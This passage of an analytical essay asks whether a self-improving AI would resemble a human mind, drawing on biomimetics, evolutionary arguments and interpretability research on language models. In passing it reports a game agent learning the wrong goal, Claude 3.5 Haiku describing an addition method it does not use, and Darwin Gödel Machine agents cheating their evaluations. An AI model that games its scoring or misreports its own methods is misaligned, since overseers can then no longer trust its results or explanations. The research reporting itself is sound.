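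A more sympathetic reply to Belrose and Pope defended counting as a starting point for someone who knows very little. In its example, Bob went to a restaurant in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Without knowing Bob's tastes, it seems sensible to guess that he ate Chinese food, though learning that he loves Mexican food should quickly change that guess.

This is right about Bob. A city has 1,000 Chinese restaurants because many people there eat at them, so their number is evidence about what Bob might like. But almost all the designs in mind design space exist only as possibilities, so their number is no evidence about what engineers will choose. The post on Bertrand's paradox gives counting arguments some weight, but less the further they are from how people really train AI.

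### What engineers select

Engineers search only part of the space of possible minds. They start from methods they already know, and most of what they know about intelligence comes from humans. They train language models on text that people wrote, which rewards a model for writing what a person would have written. They also need products that customers can talk to and trust, so they have a commercial reason to discard systems that behave too strangely.

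In *Self-Aware AI*, the Swiss writer Rolf Dobelli (2015) went further and argued that humans can't build a truly alien mind, because whatever they create will reflect their goals and values and so stay close to human thinking. In his view, an alien mind would have to evolve on its own. Evolution needed about two billion years to get from complex cells to human thought, though with luck it might have taken a tenth of that. Dobelli doubted that evolution in silicon would be more than a hundred or a thousand times faster, so he estimated that an alien mind would take roughly a million years to evolve.

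Dobelli's argument is much stronger for motives than for design. He counted trading algorithms and systems that balance electrical grids as "humanoid" because they serve human purposes, but a program can serve a human purpose by a method no human uses, as a chess engine does. His figure of a million years also depends on the assumption that only something like natural evolution can produce an alien design. AlphaEvolve keeps the edits that its evaluator scores well, whether or not a person would have thought of them, and takes far less time than natural evolution.

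He also considered whether a humanlike AI could design an alien one, but dismissed the idea by citing a biologists' saying that evolution is cleverer than you are. Another contributor to the same collection, Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), was almost certain that people would make an alien intelligence within 200 years. This writer thought people might first have to invent intermediate minds to help them, so they wouldn't have to design something so different from the human mind alone. Neither writer gave much evidence.

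Engineers who start with a humanlike program could also make it less humanlike as they try to improve its performance. Suppose the program begins with many humanlike features, and each round of development replaces a tenth of those that remain with something that scores better. About 35 per cent are left after ten rounds and 12 per cent after twenty, although nobody intended this. But engineers will keep the humanlike features if those are what make the program perform well.

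Which of these happens depends partly on what the program has to do. Sloman later proposed studying "niche space", the possible sets of requirements for a design, alongside the designs themselves. He didn't expect any one architecture to be right, since different designs can succeed in different ways. Unlike an AI in a data centre, a brain has to grow from a single cell and run on the energy in food. But an AI that works with people shares some of the brain's other requirements, such as following a conversation. Sloman's approach suggests that such an AI might resemble a human in some respects but not others.

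Training can also select for something its designers did not intend. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. The AI learned to go right whether or not the coin was there. When the researchers moved the coin in only a couple of per cent of the training games, the AI learned to go for the coin instead. Countless strange strategies would also have fitted the new examples, so anyone judging the odds by counting strategies would have thought this result nearly impossible.

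Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have since argued that AIs trained by anything like present methods will be fundamentally alien, with preferences very different from human ones. This claim is about what training selects, so it doesn't have to depend on the size of the space of possible minds. But a critical response, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, objects that they support it with an analogy to evolution and offer no theory that data could test. The coin experiment fits either view, since the AI first learned the wrong goal and then, with better data, learned what looked like the right one.

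### Resemblance needs a cause

The post on Bertrand's paradox gives a biological example of how selection can produce outcomes that are rare among the possibilities. The author supposes that only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs. Yet many such animals have legs, because natural selection favoured them.

The counting argument shows that a detailed resemblance between a program and a human mind would need a cause, because two complicated designs are extremely unlikely to match in detail by accident. Yudkowsky, who drew human minds as a tiny dot on his map of possible minds, explained their similarity by the fact that members of a sexually reproducing species can't differ very much from one another. A program might resemble a human mind because its builders copied the brain, because it learned from human text,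 or because the problem has so few good solutions that engineers and evolution arrive at the same one.

Let c be the probability that some such cause is strong enough to make the first self-improving program humanlike. If the chance of an accidental match is close to zero, then

P(D|S) ≈ 1 − c

Someone who puts c at 0.3 should put P(D|S) at about 0.7, whether the space contains a billion designs or 2 to the power of a trillion. c can also differ between the senses of resemblance. Training on human text might justify a c of 0.8 for behaviour but only 0.2 for architecture, and P(D|S) would then be 0.2 for behaviour and 0.8 for architecture.

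## Inventions that do what nature does

To estimate c, a forecaster can look at machines that engineers built to do something living things already did, and count how often their designs turned out like nature's. This reference class suits D better than Davidson's or Hanson's because it shows what the successful design was like.

Lists of inventions inspired by nature make copying seem to happen every time, because people compile them from cases where somebody copied nature. The biophysicist Otto Schmitt coined the word *biomimetics* in the 1950s for copying living things on purpose. He had already built devices that imitate the way signals travel along a squid's nerves, as Vazquez (2016) recounts in *Welcome to the New Journal Biomimetics*. The Naked Scientists' *Biomimetics borrowing biology* adds Velcro, whose inventor got the idea from burrs that stuck to his dog's coat, and a building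 in Harare that keeps cool with ducts like those in a termite mound. It is fairer to start with a function and then see what engineers did than to start with examples like these.

### Six functions

| Function | What the machine shares with living things | What differs | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | Wings that produce lift; control by twisting the wings | An engine and propellers; wings that do not flap | An engine turns a propeller more easily than it flaps a wing |
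| Movement on land | Almost nothing | Wheels | People can build roads, and a living wheel would need blood vessels across a spinning joint |
| Vision | A lens that throws an image onto a light-sensitive surface | Film or silicon instead of living cells | Factories can make film and silicon but not retinas |
| Travel by water | A streamlined shape | A hull that floats on the surface; oars, sails or a screw | Crews need air and dry cargo |
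| Fibres | Long molecules, which a machine pushes through fine holes as a silkworm does | Wood pulp or oil as the raw material; solvents or heat | Chemists could not make silk's proteins cheaply |
| Nitrogen fixation (turning nitrogen from the air into ammonia) | A catalyst that contains iron | Over 400°C and more than 100 atmospheres, where bacteria use an enzyme in ordinary conditions | A factory can supply heat and pressure that would kill a bacterium |

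Flight is the most famous case and one of the hardest to classify. *Brains planes blimps and algorithms* argues that planes are more like birds than like blimps, and points out that the Wright brothers spent a lot of time studying birds. They made simple models of lift, tested them in a wind tunnel and built gliders from the results. They also noticed that birds keep their balance by twisting their wing tips, so they gave the pilot cables that twisted the plane's wings. Their designs for lift and control came partly from birds, but for propulsion they ignored birds and used a petrol engine with propellers.

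People first flew in 1783, in a hot-air balloon, long before the Wrights' plane. A balloon resembles no flying animal, so anyone who predicted in 1700 that the first flying machine would look like a bird would have been wrong, although later machines did have wings. Similarly, the first self-improving program could think unlike a human, even if later programs think more as we do.

The camera resembles the eye because there are few ways to make a sharp image with light, so its inventors did not need to copy the eye. People had projected images into dark rooms for centuries before Johannes Kepler explained, in 1604, that the eye forms an image in much the same way. A machine can therefore have an architecture similar to nature's even if it originated differently.

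None of the six machines copies a whole living design. Three of them (the plane, the camera and artificial fibres) share a central principle with their natural counterparts, and the inventors of planes and fibres deliberately took at least part of that principle from living things. By Laplace's rule, the next invention has a 1/8 chance of copying a whole design, a 3/8 chance of deliberately borrowing a central principle, and a 4/8 chance of sharing one for any reason. P(D|S) would be about 0.88, 0.63 or 0.50, depending on which of these counts as resemblance.

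These figures are rough, because someone else might count the streamlined ship as a fourth resemblance or choose six other functions. Like Hanson's growth jumps, the cases are few and have little in common, but they suggest that partial resemblance is much more common than complete copying.

Engineers also work under different conditions from evolution. Bogatyrev and Bogatyreva (2009), in *TRIZ Evolution Trends in Biological and Technological Design Strategies*, attribute much of the divergence to technology having emerged to adapt the environment to human needs. Wheels, for example, are poor at crossing boulders or fallen trees, so people built roads, which no animal could count on finding.

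### The 12 per cent figure

Vincent, Bogatyreva and colleagues (2006), in *Biomimetics*, made a much larger comparison. They used TRIZ, a Russian problem-solving system that the engineer Genrich Altshuller based on patents. TRIZ describes a problem as a conflict between two requirements. An engineer picks two qualities from a list of 39, one to improve and one that would get worse as a result, and looks up the pair in a table. The table lists the most promising of 40 "inventive principles" for that pair.

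The science writer Philip Ball gives the example of something that has to be stiff yet flexible. One answer is to hinge stiff pieces together, as in a suit of armour. Another is to use a continuous material that is softer along the fold, as in an insect's outer covering.

Vincent's group made a matching table for biology. According to *The Advanced BioTRIZ Method Based on LTE and MPV*, it drew on 500 biological phenomena and 270 functions. To make the two tables easier to compare, the group sorted the solutions by whether they change a problem's materials, structure, space, time, energy or information. The principles behind biological and technical solutions were only 12 per cent similar.

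Engineers' solutions differ from nature's mostly in their use of energy. *Organismal Design and Biomimetics* reports that engineers developing materials use energy to solve problems about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for living things. At scales below a few millimetres, Ball writes, engineers almost always add energy or change its source, for instance by welding parts together. Living things more often rearrange a few materials, using information that ultimately comes from their DNA. Nitrogen fixation fits this pattern well.

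The study compared principles for solving problems and did not count machines, so its 12 per cent figure does not imply that 12 per cent of inventions resemble their natural counterparts, or that P(D|S) is 0.88. One machine can use many principles and share some of them with an animal, as the Wrights' plane did. Two designs can also share a principle and look nothing alike.

The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how much agreement chance would produce. If solutions fell evenly into six kinds, two unrelated solutions would match about 17 per cent of the time. If they fell evenly among 40 principles, they would match 2.5 per cent of the time. So 12 per cent could be less than chance or nearly five times as much, depending on how finely the solutions are sorted.

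Vincent (2023) also acknowledges in *Biomimetics with Trade-Offs* that he knows of no record of which patents Altshuller used, or of any statistical test of whether the principles overlap or leave gaps. If two principles mean nearly the same thing, a biologist and an engineer could give one solution two different labels, which would make the similarity look too low. The 12 per cent is therefore only weak evidence that engineers who are not trying to copy nature tend to solve problems differently from nature, and it can't be used as a base rate for D.

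Even engineers who deliberately copy nature usually change the design. Vincent describes a surgical probe, which surgeons could steer through the brain, based on the tube that a wasp uses to drill into wood and lay its eggs. The tube has three parts that slide along one another. The wasp pulls on two of them, whose backward-facing teeth grip the sides of the hole and steady the third part as the wasp pushes it deeper. Engineers kept the sliding parts, but they replaced the stiff tube with soft plastic so that the probe could bend around blood vessels, and the wasp's sense organs with X-ray maps.

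### Building without understanding

People built planes while much about birds was still a mystery. Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, makes this point in reply to some people who think human-level AI is far away because nobody fully understands how the brain works. Before the Wrights, few people understood how a buzzard could soar from horizon to horizon without flapping. Similarly, factories were fixing nitrogen to make ammonia by 1913, but chemists did not work out the structure of the enzyme that bacteria use to do this until the 1990s.

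Kokotajlo argues that evolution would produce a complicated brain even if a simple design could do the same work. A simple brain ten times larger would need ten times the energy and make birth harder. A longer childhood would give an animal more time to learn but also make it more likely to be eaten. So evolution packs abilities into a small brain and adds instincts, which the animal doesn't have to learn. Engineers can instead build a larger network and train it for longer.

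If this is right, the brain's complexity is almost no evidence about how hard AI is. Suppose someone thinks the probability that a large, simple network would be enough for AI is 0.5. If evolution would produce a complicated brain with probability 0.95 whether or not such a network is enough, then learning that the brain is complicated leaves their estimate at 0.5.

Kokotajlo cites an AI Impacts comparison of how efficiently birds and planes use energy to fly, and says that planes don't come anywhere near birds. A bird that wasted as much energy as a plane would probably die quickly, but people can buy more fuel for a plane. Artificial networks are likewise far less efficient than the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts (Psychiatric Times, 2026). AI companies make up for this by buying more electricity.

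Kokotajlo also had an assistant collect the power and weight of engines from before and after the Wrights' flight. Planes arrived around the time engines first matched bird muscle in power per unit of weight. He concluded that the decade of the plane's invention depended on engines, and that who invented it depended on insight and experiment. By analogy, human-level AI might arrive within a few years of networks reaching the size of a human brain and training for the equivalent of a human lifetime. He had guessed that engine power was the crucial variable before he saw the data, which makes the result more impressive, but he still called it weak evidence about AI.

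Human flight is a single example, and we are judging it in hindsight. Nuclear fusion powers the sun, and its crucial variables (temperature, pressure and control of the hot gas) have been clear for decades, but nobody has built a commercial fusion power station. Flight may also be unusually easy to invent. It evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, whereas human-level intelligence has evolved only once.

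More power may not solve every problem either. Kokotajlo imagined that with engines a hundred times stronger, almost anyone could have built a crude flying machine with two large rotors and a low centre of gravity. But a low centre of gravity doesn't keep a hovering machine upright, so its inventor would still have had to find a way to control it.

Kokotajlo accepts that some feature of the brain could delay AI. Anyone who argues this must show that AI needs the feature and that engineers won't find it soon after they have enough computing power. He thinks there is a decent case for the brain's ability to learn from little data. An AI that needs far more experience than a person might make too many expensive mistakes to run a company, and larger networks might not close the gap. He is not convinced, because someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that flying machines would need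 a bird's energy efficiency and control. Flying machines turned out not to need that efficiency, and control was easier to achieve than it had looked.

Kokotajlo's argument is about when AI will arrive, but it also affects D. If engineers can leave out most of what makes the brain complicated, both P(S) and P(D|S) rise. If AI needs some feature that only neuroscience can reveal, both may fall. Averaging each probability across the two views before multiplying therefore gives too low an answer, whereas in the whole brain emulation example it gave too high an answer. Suppose the two views are equally likely, and P(S) and P(D|S) are both 0.8 on one view and both 0.4 on the other. The correct joint probability is 0.40, but multiplying the averages gives 0.36.

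### The evolutionary argument

The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers argued that because evolution, a blind process, produced human intelligence, engineers, who can plan ahead, can probably produce it too. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) divide this into two arguments. The first is that evolution's success suggests the problem isn't extremely hard, without specifying how engineers will solve it. The second is that engineers could solve it by rerunning evolution on a computer.

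Rerunning evolution would take an enormous amount of computation. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that the world's insects have about 10²⁴ neurons, and allow 10²⁵ for all animals. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second. Simulating a billion years in one year means running a billion times faster than life, so the computer would need

10²⁵ × 10³ × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ operations per second

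Their estimates range from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, depending on how a neuron is modeled. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote reached 10¹⁶. If computers continue to get ten times faster every 6.7 years, as they did in the years before, reaching 10³⁷ would take about 140 years.

Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, since evolution was not directed at intelligence and much of it went into things like immune systems. A commenter in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* suggested that modern training methods might reduce the computing needed by a factor of 10¹⁰, and that testing each creature in an hour instead of a lifetime might reduce it by another 10⁵. The speed required would still be 10²², a million times that of the supercomputer. Another commenter objected that the original estimate covers only the neurons and omits the harder problem of designing tests that select for general intelligence.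 Shulman and Bostrom doubted that the savings would be large enough to make the project practical, so the evolutionary case for AI depends mostly on the claim that the problem is not extremely hard.

The problem with that claim is an *observation selection effect*. Intelligence might evolve on nearly every planet with life, or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In both cases, everyone who asks how often it evolves lives on a planet where it did. We may therefore be unable to infer anything from our own existence about how hard it was for intelligence to evolve.

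Philosophers disagree about how to reason in this situation. According to the *Self-Sampling Assumption*, people should reason as if they were picked at random from all observers in some reference class. According to the *Self-Indication Assumption*, they should also favour theories on which more observers exist. Suppose someone gives equal odds to an easy theory, on which intelligence evolves on every planet with life, and a hard theory, on which it evolves on one in a million. If they use only the Self-Sampling Assumption, with intelligent beings as the reference class, the odds stay equal. Adding the Self-Indication Assumption makes the easy theory a million times as likely.

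That is a very strong conclusion to draw from almost no evidence. The Self-Indication Assumption also implies that anyone who thinks there is any chance that the world contains infinitely many observers like us must become certain that it does. Shulman and Bostrom therefore looked for evidence that would count even without the assumption.

Animals outside the human line provide some evidence about how hard it was for intelligence to evolve. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, but octopuses evolved memory and tool use separately. Crows and elephants are clever too. Our existence guarantees that intelligence evolved among our own ancestors, but not that anything similar evolved elsewhere, so these cases suggest that getting from simple nervous systems to clever animals was not extremely hard. They are weaker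 evidence about the steps before the common ancestor, such as the evolution of neurons, and about the last step to human ability.

The timing of evolution gives another clue. Suppose intelligence requires several "hard steps", each of which would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets that complete them all, the steps tend to be spread fairly evenly, with a similar gap between the last step and the end of the habitable period. Earth may have about 1.1 billion habitable years left, so there have probably been only a few hard steps. Hanson calculated that with seven hard steps, only 21 per cent of planets that produce intelligence would do so as early as Earth did. The model also implies that at most one hard step has happened in the six million years since human and chimpanzee ancestors separated.

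Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument but does not defeat it. The argument is therefore a reason to raise P(S) somewhat, if human-level AI could improve itself. It leaves D open, because evolution's success doesn't show that engineers will arrive at the same design. Octopuses, which solve problems with most of their neurons in their arms, are weak evidence that engineers could arrive at a different one. But nobody knows whether such a design could reach human ability.

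### How minds differ from wings

Flight is much easier to specify than thought. Anyone can see whether a machine has left the ground, but people disagree about which abilities make up a mind. Planes also do only a little of what birds do. If passengers had needed them to perch, catch insects or take off from a branch, planes would probably look more like birds. Similarly, the more of a person's work a program has to do, the more reasons there are for it to resemble a person. S requires only that the program improve itself, which leaves engineers fairly free in how they design it, unless they also want it to work with people.

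Artificial neural networks, like brains, process information through many connected units that adapt in response to feedback. But developers usually train them with backpropagation, a method that the brain may not use. They therefore resemble the Wrights' plane, which combined a principle from nature with a different source of power. Language models also learn from human writing, which has no close parallel in the table, so the table is a better guide to the architecture of a self-improving program than to how it will act.

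## How far today's systems resemble human minds

Wings and cameras are only analogies for minds, but researchers can also examine existing AI systems. Large language models matter most because they write much of the code for their own successors. If people build the first self-improving program in the same way, it will probably resemble a human mind about as much as these models do.

### Origin and architecture

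Most language models are *transformers*, a type of neural network that engineers at Google introduced in 2017 for translating text. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each one into a long list of numbers. It passes these lists through a stack of layers, where a mechanism called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each list. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. During training, a program compares these probabilities with the token that came next and adjusts billions of connection strengths to make that token more likely.

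Neural networks began as simplified models of nerve cells, but nobody designed the transformer by copying a brain. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe several differences between brains and transformers. In the brain, signals travel around loops that can keep a thought active without new input. In a transformer, they go forward through the layers once for each token, and the only loop is that the model reads back what it has written. A conversation can change the connections in a person's brain, so the person may remember it years later, but it doesn't change the model's connections. The model also has no body that could feel pleasure or pain. It learns from trillions of words, thousands of times as many as a person hears or reads in a lifetime.

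The lack of loops in a transformer may matter less than it seems. A network with 50 layers can carry out 50 steps in a row, much as a smaller network could by sending its signals around a loop 50 times. To carry out more steps than that in a row, a transformer has to produce text and use it as input.

There is also some evidence that the parts of a model work together in ways that resemble the brain. *The Connectome of a Large Language Model* examined two small versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 270 million and 1 billion connection strengths. It extracted 16,384 features (recurring patterns of activity) from each layer and linked those that tended to be active together over a million tokens of text. The resulting networks had four statistical properties also found in the brain's cortex, with similar values. This is weak evidence of a shared architecture, because the links show which features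 were active together, not how the model is wired, and very different networks can have similar statistics.

### Measuring what models represent

Two networks with different architectures might still represent the world in similar ways. A model turns each input into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. These dimensions differ between models, so researchers can't compare the points directly. Instead, they give both models the same inputs and check whether inputs whose points are close together in one model are also close together in the other.

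The simplest score measures how much two models' nearest neighbours overlap. Suppose one model processes photographs and another processes their captions. For a photograph of a beagle, the ten nearest photographs might mostly show dogs. If the captions of four of those photographs are also among the ten nearest to the beagle's caption, the overlap for the beagle is 0.4. The score is the average over all the inputs. With 1,024 inputs, unrelated models would share about 1 per cent of their neighbours (10/1,023) by chance. Another score, *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), compares the whole pattern of similarities among the inputs, both near and far.

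In 2024, Huh and colleagues used scores like these to support the *Platonic representation hypothesis*. Under this hypothesis, AI systems converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if one learns from pictures and another from text. If brains approximate the same model, a very capable AI might represent the world somewhat as people do.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two problems with the evidence that models' representations converge as the models get larger. First, CKA, a measure of how similar two representations are, tends to give wider networks higher scores even when their representations are unrelated. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. If each of 20 independent comparisons had a 5 per cent chance of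 a high score by luck, the chance of at least one high score would be 64 per cent. Larger models tend to be both wider and deeper, so these problems can make them appear to converge when they don't.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs so the captions no longer matched their photographs, and found the best match again. They repeated this many times to set a threshold that chance scores seldom exceed. They then rescaled the real score so it is 0 at the threshold and 1 for a perfect match. With a threshold of 0.3, for example, a score of 0.4 becomes (0.4 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3), or 0.14.

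Applying the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between neighbour overlap and ability stayed near 0.85. More capable models therefore match more closely in which things they represent as alike, but they may not match in how far apart they represent things.

The correction may have gone too far. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that in one family of language models, the correction turned a correlation of 0.68 into one of −0.85. The researchers could predict this drop from properties of each model on its own. When they compared a fixed layer from each model instead of searching for the best match, the original trend kept its direction after correction. They conclude that whether models converge in the whole pattern is still an open question.

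Shi and colleagues also re-examined two other tests. Koepke and colleagues found that the overlap between neighbours collapses when the set of inputs is much larger. But the larger set is a much stricter test, because ten neighbours are the closest 1 per cent of 1,000 photographs but the closest 0.01 per cent of 100,000. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis? (2026)* joined all the inputs into a tree with the shortest possible total length, and found that models increasingly share its links. Shi and colleagues found that about 88 per cent of the shared links joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so the tree mostly repeats the local evidence.

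All these studies compare models with other models. Models could resemble one another because they learned from similar data, and still represent the world quite differently from people.

### Comparisons with brain recordings

Researchers typically compare a model with a brain by recording brain activity while people read or listen. They then fit an equation that predicts the recordings from the model's internal activity on the same text, and test it on new text. *Brain-Language Model Alignment (2025)* applies the Platonic hypothesis to these comparisons. If models and brains both approximate the same reality, factors that make models converge, such as scale and competence, should also make them match brains better.

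*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure (2026)* calls the evidence that representations are converging, including with the human brain, "overwhelming". But it finds no consensus on what they are converging to.

A good match with brain activity can also mislead. An equation with 1,000 adjustable weights can fit 500 recordings perfectly even if the model's activity is random. Testing on new text removes much of this problem, but a model and a brain might both respond to something as simple as sentence length. Gröger and colleagues cite work showing that these equations can score highly even when the model isn't really like a brain, and that the choice of measure can change which model seems to match best. Researchers often report the best-matching layer here too, which favours models with more layers.

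These recordings are decent evidence that language models and brains pick up some of the same regularities, but much weaker evidence that both use them in the same way. To test that, researchers have to change something inside a model and see what happens.

### A workspace that nobody designed

According to *global workspace theory*, most of the brain's work happens in specialized processes that run without awareness. A small selection of information enters a shared workspace, where many processes can use it. A person can then talk about it, hold it in mind or reason with it. Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the version of the theory that describes how neurons might do this.

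Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models. They began by calculating how a small change at one layer would affect the model's final layer, averaged over about 1,000 texts:

J = average of ∂(final layer)/∂(this layer)

They used J to find, for each token in the model's vocabulary, the pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. Averaging separates what the model could report in many situations from what it is about to write in one particular situation. They called the space formed by combinations of a few of these patterns the *J-space*.

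In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the J-space, though it was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a similar hidden step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time.

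Other swaps affected some tasks but not others. After reading a passage in Spanish, Claude could name a famous author who wrote in the same language. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French", it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. This resembles the theory's distinction between deliberate reasoning and automatic processing. Suppressing the J-space also reduced accuracy on questions with a hidden step to almost zero, but barely affected Claude's ability to answer multiple-choice questions or judge whether a review was positive.

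The workspace is small, as the theory would predict. It accounted for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the model's activity. About 25 patterns were usually active at once, but many overlapped in meaning. A later analysis suggested they amounted to around six separate ideas. Most estimates put human working memory at three or four items.

In the brain, information seems to enter the workspace all at once or not at all, an effect known as ignition. To test for this, the researchers gave Claude a mixture of two country names and varied the proportions. In the early layers, Claude's activity changed gradually with the proportions. In layers beyond a little over a third of the way through the network, it switched sharply from one country to the other. Dehaene and Naccache still think ignition needs a fuller demonstration.

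They call the discovery a landmark because it provides a version of their theory that researchers can test in detail. They find it most interesting that nobody designed the workspace. Neither the transformer's architecture nor its training explicitly favours one, so a workspace may be a good general solution for any system that has to reason flexibly. If so, a self-improving program might keep its workspace even after replacing most of its original design.

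Anthropic's researchers studied their own company's models, and *Anthropic's External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* states that the company invited Dehaene and Naccache to comment. Both had reason to welcome support for their own theory, which other neuroscientists dispute. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, which gives the method some independent support.

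The method also finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it may miss much of the workspace. It can make the model look as if it thinks in words because it detects only words. People hold images and planned movements in mind as well as words. Attention lets Claude retrieve information from much earlier in a conversation, whereas a person's working memory fades within seconds.

### Unfamiliar arithmetic

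Other mechanisms look much less human. When Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and smaller model, adds 36 and 59, it uses two routes at once. One estimates that the sum is near 92, and the other uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to find that it ends in 5. Together they give 95. But when researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and then add the tens.

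Training can explain why the model describes one way of adding but uses another. Many texts explain how to carry a digit, so the model learned to write such explanations. It learned separately to get sums right, and nothing in its training required its explanations to match its method. The study covers short problems in one model, and its tracing technique captures only part of the model's activity.

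Other models also add in strange ways. According to IAIFI, an institute for research on AI and physics, work at MIT found that language models encode numbers as points on a helix, a corkscrew shape. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* explains a similar mechanism with circles. On a circle with ten positions, starting at 6 and moving 8 places goes past the top and ends at 4, the last digit of 14. Circles of other sizes provide other information about the sum, and the model combines all this information.

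People resemble Claude 3.5 Haiku in some ways. They memorize single-digit sums, as the model appears to have done, and they often estimate an answer before working it out. They can also be wrong about their own methods. Dehaene and Naccache point to experiments on "choice blindness", in which people explain a choice they did not make.

Calculations with several steps look more humanlike. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Gurnee and colleagues saw 21, then 42, then 49 become prominent at successive layers. A person would go through the same numbers in the same order. The model may therefore reason through humanlike steps while carrying out each one by a method that no person uses, so whether its algorithms count as humanlike depends on the level of detail at which they are examined.

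### Predicting human choices

Centaur, a language model from 2025, comes closest to a direct imitation of human behaviour. Researchers made it by further training an existing language model on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. They then tested how well it predicted the choices of people whose data were not used in training.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS (2026)* examines its results on the *two-step task*. A player first picks one of two options. Each option usually leads to its own second stage but occasionally leads to the other's, where the player picks again to try to win a reward. If a reward follows one of these rare cases, a player who just repeats whatever worked will pick the same first option again, but one who thinks about how the game works will switch, because the other option leads to that second stage more often.

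People differ in how much they use each strategy. When Centaur played the game by itself, its choices showed a similar spread, including the less effective strategies. When it predicted real players' choices, its average error was 0.51 on a logarithmic scale, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 60 per cent (e^−0.51) for the choice the person actually made. Random guessing between two options would give 50 per cent.

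The critics object that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for the more thoughtful strategy. *Not Even Wrong (2025)* calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. Centaur would probably fit any data with statistical regularities, whether or not the data came from people, so its success doesn't show how people choose.

This is a fair criticism of Centaur as a theory of the mind, but it doesn't establish that Centaur works differently from a person. Training can create a mechanism nobody designed, as the workspace in Claude suggests, so researchers would have to trace what happens inside Centaur to learn whether it works as a person does. For D, a bigger weakness is that people trained Centaur specifically to reproduce human choices, including bad ones, and an engineer who wants a self-improving program has little reason to do that.

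### Errors and uneven abilities

Ordinary chatbots make some human mistakes without special training. Antikythera's *Generality* describes tests that psychologists designed to reveal mental shortcuts. In one well-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Chatbots that have to answer at once tend to use the same kinds of shortcut as people, and working through the problem step by step makes them behave more like someone thinking slowly. But questions like this and their usual wrong answers appear all over the internet, so a chatbot can learn the mistake from text without having whatever causes it in people.

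Claude's trouble with ignoring things is harder to explain as imitation. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to copy a sentence while ignoring an unrelated concept. The concept appeared in the J-space more often than when they did not mention it, but less often than when they asked Claude to concentrate on it. People have a similar problem when told not to think of a white bear.

Researchers have also traced the cause of a factual error by Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked to name a paper by a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper by other people, but it replied that it didn't know when asked about a less famous researcher. It appears to decline such questions by default, but recognizing a name can switch off this response even when the model has no answer. People also mistake familiarity for knowledge, though the mechanism may be different.

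The pattern of abilities looks much less human. In the laboratories' own tests, some models beat people at optimization but solved few complex debugging problems. A person that good at optimization would usually solve more of the debugging problems. A model can retrieve a detail from many pages earlier in a conversation, but without an external record it remembers nothing of that conversation the next day. These gaps matter for self-improvement because a program could be far better than people at finding faster code and still need them to notice that an experiment makes no sense.

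### Imitation and reward

Training on human text rewards a model for writing what a person would have written, but doesn't directly reward it for reaching those words in the same way. Two methods of addition that give 95 for 36 + 59 do equally well on that example, and the text rarely records how the writer thought. Training therefore tends to favour whichever method the network can learn most easily. That may be a human method if the task has few good solutions, which could be how the workspace arose.

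Many developers now also train models by reward. The model tries a problem, a person or program scores the result, and training makes successful attempts more likely. If the score depends only on the result, this training no longer pushes the model to write what a person would write.

Suppose a model uses a humanlike method on 80 per cent of problems, with a success rate of 50 per cent, and an unfamiliar method on the rest, with a success rate of 90 per cent. If each round of training multiplies each method's share by its success rate, then rescales the shares to total 100 per cent, the humanlike method's share falls to 69 per cent after one round and 41 per cent after three. If the humanlike method worked better, its share would grow instead. So reward moves a model away from human methods only where better ones exist and the model sometimes tries them.

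The best available test compares a *base model*, which has only learned to predict text, with the same model after *post-training*, which usually includes training by reward. Gurnee and colleagues found that the base model already had a workspace, but one that didn't favour any particular point of view. After post-training, reactions such as empathy and concern about safety appeared in the J-space while the model was reading a user's message. When the model failed to suppress a thought, the word "damn" appeared there. In this respect, post-training seems to have made the model more like a person.

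But developers post-train chatbots partly to respond in ways that people like, so it isn't surprising that the result seems more human. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of reward from that of the other parts of post-training. A program rewarded only for faster code or better test scores might develop very differently. Some of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents, for example, found a way to cheat. People cheat on tests too, so this isn't clearly alien, but it shows how far a method can drift from what its designers intended.

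### How different are they?

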